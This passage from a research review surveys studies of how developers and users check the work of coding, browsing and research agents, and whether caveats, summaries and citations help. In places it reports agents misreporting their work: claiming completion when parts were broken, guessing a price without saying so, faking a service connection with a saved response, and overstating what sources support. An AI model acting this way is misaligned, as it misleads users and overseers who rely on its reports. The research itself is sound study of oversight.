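In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, mostly because they did not check the right thing. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. The order varied between participants but was the same in both of a participant's rounds.

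The agent inserted its code directly into the file. Participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. Before they could move on, the code had to pass automated checks whose contents they could not see. The checks missed silent defects but caught visible failures, which came with a comment explaining what was wrong. In the billing task, for example, the visibly failing code returned an empty result when given valid charges.

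Some silent defects were much harder to catch than others.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
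| Order a waiting list | Uses the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total a member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The refund error was the easiest to catch. Nearly everyone missed the error in class times, yet people were about as confident in that code as in the rest. People were highly confident in most cases where they missed an error, so a developer who checks only until they feel sure would usually stop too early.

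Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes per task when they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra five minutes repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. When they caught a defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%). They may have been reading and thinking, which a log of test runs and clicks would not record.

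In 23 of the 71 attempts, people made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. A specific caveat could have helped most in attempts like these.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so frequent use doesn't seem to teach people to find the agents' mistakes.

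These people had to hand over working code, so they could not simply reject a wrong answer, as participants in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment could. Nearly all of them checked, but they were taking part in a study and knew someone would assess their code.

### What changed after feedback

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had actually performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They also recognised the defect more often, in 54% of attempts, up from 31%. Their rate of extra checking stayed about the same. They went beyond the required checks in about 92% of attempts in the first round and 91% in the second.

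One participant, who had expected all three solutions to be right, learned that one had failed and said "I checked more thoroughly in the second round". Participants had already read that the automated checks were incomplete, but learning that they had personally approved faulty code may have affected them more. Everyone received feedback, though, so the improvement could have come from practice instead.

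They got better at finding errors, but their average confidence in tasks with a silent defect fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

If feedback was the cause, a company could try telling developers when a change they approved turns out to be faulty. Someone would have to find the errors first, which might take months for an error in handling a rare kind of refund.

### How long a visible failure kept people alert

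The visible failures allow a rough test of whether one warning makes people more careful with the next piece of work. Overall, the warning did not make participants more careful, though the timing may have mattered. They caught 39% of silent defects before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those after it.

| When the silent defect appeared | Caught |
|---|---|
| Before the round's visible failure | 14 of 36 (39%) |
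| Immediately after the visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After the visible failure and one correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people check more carefully, and that a single success may end the effect. If so, an occasional alarming report may not keep developers alert, because a good agent produces many correct changes between its failures, and each of them could restore the developer's trust.

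The numbers are too small to settle this, since the 11 attempts came from only six people. The difference between 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 was statistically significant (*p* = 0.046) and remained so after adjustment for task difficulty. But if those six people had caught two defects instead of one, a simple comparison of the attempts would have given a *p*-value of about 0.14. The published counts are also inconsistent, since a 40% catch rate after a visible failure implies 14 catches and the two groups total only 13.

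The fall to 9% is odd, because if the extra care had simply worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about 39%, its level before a visible failure. A success after a failure may reassure people more than a success alone, perhaps because they feel the problem is behind them. Another possible explanation is that the six people were unlucky or less skilled. The improvement immediately after a failure was also small, with 12 catches in 24 attempts, compared with about nine at a rate of 39%.

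The comparison is also confounded, because by the second round everyone had seen a visible failure in the first, including the people whose silent defect came "before" it. A larger study would need to vary the timing of failures separately and follow people for longer than one session, as Dissanayake and colleagues recommend.

A larger study of this kind would still measure how a warning about one task affects the next, but a caveat is meant to make the developer check the code it describes. It could do that well even if its effect was gone by the next day, as long as the agent wrote another caveat the next time it was uncertain.

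### Why a failed check is different from a hedge

A failed check gave participants much more reason to act than a hedge would have. They could not move on until the code passed, whereas a developer can approve a change without acting on "refunds should still work". The failure was also evidence of a real fault, because it came from running the code, and it came with a comment describing the fault. A hedge is only a sign that the agent has doubts, and the code may be fine.

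Participants' response to failed checks is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a hedge. If anything, it suggests an upper limit on that response, because a hedge that people can skip, and that sometimes accompanies correct code, is unlikely to hold their attention better than a check that stops them from continuing and is always right.

An agent that doubts part of its code, such as how it handles refunds, can write a test for that part. If the test fails, the developer no longer has to decide whether to take the doubt seriously. But the agent could write a bad test, and developers may not notice.

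Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that specifies what must be true at that point in a program, for example that a total equals charges minus refunds. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and they reported similar confidence in both kinds of judgement. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit.

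If an agent's code handles refunds incorrectly, its test could therefore contain the same error, and about half of reviewers might approve the test. The fourth view's proposal to supply ready-made checks still makes sense, but it moves part of the problem from the code to the check. A short test is usually easier to read than the code it covers, which should help a developer who knows what a refund should do.

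### What reviewers say they require

Developers usually receive an agent's work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review before it becomes part of the main program. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written by AI.

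About 65% of respondents reported lower initial trust in AI-written changes, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for changes written by people. Respondents also relied less on the number of tests for AI-written changes, which is sensible when the agent may have written the tests.

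The developers' answers about remaining doubt are the most relevant to the question of caveats. If they were still unsure about a change at the end of a review, 19.4% said they would block one written by a person, and 43.9% said they would block one written by AI. The rest might approve the AI-written change with conditions or ask for more information, which can be reasonable if the risk is small.

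Reviewers also said they would pause over unclear ownership more often when AI wrote the change (29.3%) than when a person did (14.6%). They can ask a colleague why refunds are missing and expect someone to maintain the code, but the person who submits an agent's work may not understand it well enough to answer.

Records of real projects suggest less careful checking than these self-reports do. Estes and colleagues cite research showing that most pull requests written by agents receive no review, and that other agents often carry out the reviews that do take place. In another study they cite, about 80% of changes written with AI by people who did not own the code went through without an explicit review.

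The survey and the records don't necessarily conflict. People may apply high standards to the changes they review but let most through unreviewed. The projects in the records may also differ from the survey respondents' workplaces. But a caveat in a pull request can't help if nobody opens the pull request, however strict reviewers say they are.

Practitioners make similar claims in public posts. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) used such posts to build a theory that scepticism towards AI code makes reviews deeper, more effective and slower. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that people who caught silent defects took longer, but the posts can't show whether sceptical reviewers find more errors.

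### Telling reviewers that AI helped write the code

If reviewers are as wary of AI as they say, they should judge code differently when told that AI helped to write it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested this with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly told them that the author had or had not used AI and was a junior or a very senior engineer.

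Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments reviewers left. The study was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one an earlier experiment found at a Chinese technology company. Engineers did rate identical code as slightly worse when they believed a junior colleague had written it.

The researchers think AI use no longer carries a stigma among these engineers, 98% of whom had used it to generate code. Some participants may also have overlooked the disclosure, which was part of a short message beside the code. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of written feedback when the message disclosed AI use and in 7 of 236 when it did not, so at least a few noticed the disclosure.

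In the survey, most people reported lower trust in AI-written changes. This result may differ because the message in the experiment named a human author who had used AI as a tool, while the survey was about changes written mostly by AI. People may trust a colleague who uses AI more than an agent working alone.

The experiment also measured bias, which is different from checking. The code was identical with and without the disclosure, so a fair reviewer should have given it the same ratings. Three of the four pieces of code contained deliberate bugs, but the published results do not compare how many of them reviewers found. The comment counts suggest that many people did not look very hard. Some left no comments even on code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

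A statement that the author used AI is also closer to a disclaimer than to a caveat, so its lack of effect is weak evidence of how reviewers would respond to a specific doubt about refunds.

Other research on labeling code as AI-generated has produced mixed results. According to Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues gave 385 developers proposed code revisions and found that attributing them to AI had no clear effect. The developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. Estes and colleagues cite work by Khojah and colleagues in which reviewers spent longer on code marked as AI-generated and paid more attention to its logic. A label may make reviewers generally more careful in some settings, but the code's complexity seems to have more effect on whether they find errors.

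AI systems also review code and recommend whether to accept it. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, varied how much explanation such a system gave 34 participants. People trusted the system most when it gave comments and explained them beside the relevant lines. They agreed with it most often, 89% of the time, when it gave comments without those explanations. The extra explanations may have given people more to question. Review times did not differ significantly. The study did not vary the system's stated uncertainty.

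### The checks people describe

Surveys can cover months of ordinary work, unlike laboratory sessions, but they depend on people's memory and honesty. Three recent surveys cover how people check AI-written code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) includes 116 people. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) includes 203 developers who use coding agents. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 accounts from researchers who write code, each describing one task done with AI in 2025.

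| Check | *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* | Wu and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 73% | – | 53% |
| Used automated tests | 27% | 38% | 3% |
| Had another person review it | 21% | 21% | 2% |

The scientists described their checks in their own words and may have left some out, so the low figures in the last column probably understate how much checking they did. Still, in both surveys that asked about running the code, most people ran it and looked at whether the result seemed right, and far fewer used tests or a second reader.

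Running the code catches visible failures but often misses silent defects. Scientists may also have no right answer to compare with the output, because they often write code to find out something they don't already know.

O'Brien and colleagues found that people's confidence in their ability to judge the output was associated with their confidence in the AI and in themselves, but had no reliable link to the checks they described. This matches a laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people who missed defects were nearly as confident as those who caught them.

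In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, a quarter of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99% of respondents had accepted code in which they later found a subtle bug. Those who said they read more carefully were less likely to say they relaxed their checks when the AI presented an answer confidently (a correlation of −0.62). This fits the third view, in which an AI's confidence takes the place of checking. But respondents were describing their own behavior, and people who think of themselves as careful may give the careful answer to every question.

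Interviews help explain why people choose quick checks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many relied on substitutes for reading the code:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
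- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the agent's explanations and its summary of the changes.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject well enough to judge.

The last habit is the most worrying, because developers check least where they are least able to spot an error by eye. One developer read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and then released it, saying, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works". Another developer pointed out that an agent's explanations of its own actions are sometimes wrong, but "It is very confident, so you don't get to know".

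Not everyone took these shortcuts. One developer reported reading and approving every line, because colleagues might need to know exactly what the code did. Some others checked code strictly when it would join a large existing system and less strictly when it was a prototype. This is close to what a sensible person would do, because an error in a prototype usually does less harm.

A developer who skims the agent's closing message without ever opening the refund code may still notice a caveat there. But someone who takes passing tests as proof that the code works has little reason to follow up on a doubt in the same message. The developers in these interviews mostly gave agents small tasks, and anyone who now hands over a day's work at a time will have much more to skim.

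### Approving what the agent does

Reviewing code is only part of overseeing an agent, which may also run commands, read private files or change a live system. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

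Their answers fit the high approval rates in Claude Code's records of permission prompts. They also show that developers who are careful with one task aren't necessarily careful with another. A developer might test refunds thoroughly and still let the agent change the live billing database without reading the command.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Learning about problems probably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and see more approval requests, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

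In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has added or removed, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review. These included reading secret files and running destructive commands. The survey can't show whether inspecting diffs makes developers more careful about approvals or whether cautious developers do both.

These are also self-reports. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, incomplete answers and suspiciously fast responses. The percentages describe these respondents better than they describe developers in general.

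When supervising agents, 57% of respondents found it very or extremely demanding to deal with doubts about whether the output was correct and complete. A list of vague caveats would add to that burden. But about 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

Many developers surveyed wanted agents to raise doubts earlier. About 57% wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical code. But an agent can ask about an ambiguity only if it notices it. The survey also did not test whether people would answer such questions more carefully than they approve commands.

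## What users check in the work of research and browsing agents

A developer who doubts the billing change can run it and see what happens to a refund. Users of research and browsing agents, which search websites and documents and return an answer or a report, often have no equivalent test. If a parent asks an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, the agent returns a dollar amount, and the parent can't tell from the number alone whether it is right.

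The parent could check the prices by looking them up, but that is most of the work they wanted the agent to do. The agent may have taken prices from several pages and guessed the ones it couldn't find. It may have made choices the parent never considered, such as which day the family would visit. If it found no family discount, the parent can't tell whether none exists or the agent looked in the wrong place. The parent was probably doing something else while the agent worked.

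### Where the aquarium answer goes wrong

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that controls a web browser, on three tasks at once. One task was to work out the savings for two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, who would visit the Seattle Aquarium four times a year. Participants could read the agent's trace (the record of its steps), look at its screenshots or take over the browser.

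Ten of the 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. The researchers did not count this as an error because the task didn't mention residency. Two participants noticed the assumption, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

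If an adult ticket costs *a*, a youth ticket costs *y*, the passes cost *m* in total and the two-year-old gets in free, the family saves 4(2*a* + *y*) − *m*. The table uses invented prices, including $300 for the passes.

| Prices the agent uses | Adult ticket | Youth ticket | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, non-resident, youth price guessed | $40 | $28 | $132 |
| Weekday, non-resident, real youth price | $40 | $32 | $148 |
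| Weekday, resident | $34 | $26 | $76 |
| Weekend, non-resident | $46 | $36 | $212 |

The assumptions about residency and the day of the visit change the answer here by $72 and $64, respectively. The guess changes it by only $16, even though it sounds like the worst fault.

The agent could usefully tell the parent that it guessed a youth price of $28, that it used weekday prices for non-residents, and that residents would save only about half as much. The parent knows where the family lives and when they are likely to visit, so they can check the residency and weekday assumptions without opening a web page. They can check the guessed price with one search. If the agent said only "Prices may vary," that would be true, but the parent wouldn't know what to check.

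The real aquarium charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest price, and one only weekend prices. No agent could have known which to use, so a caveat about the day would have served partly as a question about which one the user wanted.

The agent might not have known there was anything to disclose. When it looked up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, it consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. That museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website has a box that residents must tick. The layout of each site seems to have determined whether the agent treated the family as residents.

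Participants sometimes noticed a problem and carried on. One saw that the agent was not using the official website, which "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it. Another, who was ordering a pizza with side dishes, read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

### Why a sensible plan can hide a mistake

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter summaries in a second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A "citation" summary briefly justified the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement it had met.

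Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were right. Each summary came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

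The three summaries covered different tasks, which may explain some of the differences. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement. On wrong answers, the flowchart and the specification differed by six judgements out of 23.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake easy to make because it shows that the agent looked up ticket prices but doesn't show that it invented one of them.

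Participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other summaries gave an impression of confidence. Participants went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. Some of these returns came from confusion, since several people found it hard to connect a list of requirements to what the agent had done.

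### Listing the agent's assumptions

Of the features tested on browsing tasks, a list of assumptions seems to be the closest to an agent's caveats. In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added requirements and assumptions to Magentic-UI's full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

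Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. Values of about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large.

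| | Ordinary trace | With requirements and assumptions | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

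People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, although the interval for that difference includes zero. The published averages imply that they caught the same number of errors with each interface, 13 of the 24 wrong answers. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because they wrongly rejected none of the right answers, compared with two when they used the ordinary trace.

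The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a right one, so they had some sense that the answer might be wrong. With the new interface, the two groups were about equally confident. Someone who feels uneasy about an answer might come back to it before buying the passes, and the new interface seems to have removed that unease. HANSEL, which helped people check the work of web agents, also raised confidence much more clearly than accuracy.

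The cause may be the green ticks rather than the assumptions. The researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. An agent that copied this design would put caveats next to confident claims, some of them false. The study can't separate the effects of the caveats from those of the claims, and it was too small to measure any of these differences precisely.

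A list of assumptions also may not reveal the kinds of errors the agent made. In one task, it concluded that no film with the actress Isabelle Adjani met the user's conditions, when *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. In another, it named one member of Apple's board when the correct answer was three members. Overlooking a film is a mistake rather than an assumption, but the agent could still describe its search, for example by naming the list of films it used, so that the user could look for gaps. Several participants said they would want a search engine to confirm that nothing was missing.

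The study suggests that a caveat naming an assumption can save time for people who are already checking the agent's work. It gives no sign that they find more errors, and it gives reason to worry about how a tidy list of assumptions affects people who miss an error. Participants expected the assumptions to be more useful in everyday work than in the study. That is plausible, because each of the study's tasks had one accepted answer, while a parent planning aquarium visits has preferences that the agent can't see.

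### Choosing which decisions to show

An agent can make hundreds of small choices during a long task, and a list of them all would be as hard to read as the trace. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether a second model, called a monitor, could pick out the decisions that deserve a user's attention.

One of their tests used 100 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did. The researchers cut off each record just before the objection and asked the monitor which decision the user should check. Given the plain record, the eight models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of sessions. Grouping the record into requests, actions and responses raised the range to 37–61%.

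Monitors did worse on longer tasks, where users most need help. For three of the models, the average success rate with the plain record was 67% in the shortest third of sessions and 42% in the longest third. Grouping the record raised the rate for the longest third to 53%. The test also covers only decisions that users noticed and disliked, so it includes nothing like the residency assumption that ten of the 12 aquarium participants overlooked.

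Sun and colleagues also connected their system to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for five research tasks based on problems that other researchers had documented. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the system and in none without it. In one task, a new method scored higher than the old one, but the two had received different search budgets, so the improvement could not be credited to the method. In another, a connection to an outside service appeared to work, but the agent had reused a saved response without contacting the service.

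These caveats are good because each identifies a conclusion the evidence doesn't support and shows what to check. Five chosen cases can't show how often the system would succeed elsewhere. The researchers also did not measure whether users check more carefully when they see such caveats.

Directing people to the right items can improve their checking without making them check more. When Mei and colleagues tested ranked doubts on long written answers, people wasted fewer checks than they did with sentence labels, even though they inspected about as many items (10 versus 12). A monitor that misses half of the important decisions would be much less useful for choosing what to check.

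### When a question seems simple

People also choose what to check by how hard the question looks. In *VizCopilot*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that answers questions using a company's emails, files and calendars. Alongside each answer, a map of the company's documents highlighted the ones the chatbot had used. Fourteen people tried an ordinary version of the chatbot and then the one with the map, using the records of an invented company.

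Participants were less likely to check an answer when their question "felt" simple, but the researchers observed that this feeling was often mistaken. One of the study's questions, "Who is Liam Johnson?", seems simple, but the company had several employees with that name, and the chatbot merged them into one person. Ten of the 14 participants spotted this kind of error when they looked at the underlying files.

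The aquarium question has the same problem, because the arithmetic is easy and the prices are the hard part. A caveat that the records may describe more than one Liam Johnson could correct the user's impression. Lee and colleagues suggest adding confidence or uncertainty scores for this purpose, but their prototype had none.

The map also showed the documents the chatbot had not used, which a list of sources can't do. If someone asked for everything related to marketing and the main marketing topic stayed dark, they could see that the answer had left something out.

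Everyone used the ordinary chatbot first, so people may have noticed more with the map only because they had practised. The study was also qualitative, so its finding about simple questions is an observation, not a measured difference.

### Whether readers open the citations

Research reports usually come with citations, which readers can use to check the claims. The largest public record of how readers use them comes from Asta, a set of research tools from the Allen Institute for AI. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs of more than 200,000 queries from February to August 2025. One Asta tool writes a report on a scientific question, with citations that open short excerpts and links to the papers.

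Readers followed at least one link to a paper in only 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated as high quality, and in 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. Some readers will have checked the excerpts instead, so these figures understate how much readers checked.

Readers clicked citations more often in the better reports. We would expect the opposite if they were clicking out of suspicion. They may have been looking for something worth reading, and the researchers treat a click as a sign that the report was useful. Citation clicks are therefore a doubtful measure of verification.

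People opened the excerpts 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first. This suggests that users don't always check less as a tool becomes familiar, although people who liked the excerpts may also have been more likely to keep using the tool. In the logs, readers also skipped the introduction 43% of the time, and each section showed only a one-sentence summary until they opened it. Many would therefore miss a caveat that appeared only in the introduction or deep in a section.

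People seem to check few references even when they are asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 students were told to evaluate the accuracy of each answer. They used references most with ChatGPT, but even then they clicked on only about 12% of them. Some researchers admit to similar habits in their own work. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers said they cite papers that an AI suggested without reading them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly.

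No published study seems to have varied the caveats in a research report and logged whether readers then opened the citations. Villavicencio and colleagues found that scores on each step of the reasoning in short medical answers reduced clicks on links. The closest large experiment on search answers, Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), measured trust rather than checking. It showed answers from Google's AI search to 4,927 people in the United States. Adding reference links raised trust about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid.

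Highlighting the AI's confidence lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low, so it seems to have made people warier in general. People who trusted the AI more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results, which is another sign that clicks don't measure doubt.

### Qualifications that never reach the report

Opening a citation can also give false reassurance. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied reports whose conclusions are stronger than the evidence behind them. One report concluded that a newer way of generating images looked more promising than systems built around the image generator Stable Diffusion. In a paper it cited, people did prefer the newer model's images, but a table showed the model scoring worse than a version of Stable Diffusion on a different test. A reader who opened the paper and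 stopped at the human ratings would have thought the claim was supported.

The researchers used language models to collect evidence for and against each conclusion and rate how much the conclusion overstated the evidence as a whole. Each of the seven systems they tested materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on each of four sets of questions. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was between 85% and 93%. These rates may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the "materially overstated" ratings.

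The agents often hadn't read their sources. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied mainly on search results, which may leave out a study's limitations and so keep the agents from reporting them.

The researchers then gave both agents the full text of their sources and told them to match each claim to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. For Luna, the instructions alone reduced the share only to 26%, and the documents alone only to 23%.

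The better reports differed in more than their number of hedges. One original report, on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, advised that protection for old knowledge should be soft and never permanent. The revised version listed permanent freezing among several methods that can work. It expressed no doubt, but it no longer ruled out an option that the evidence supported, and readers could learn about that option without opening a citation.
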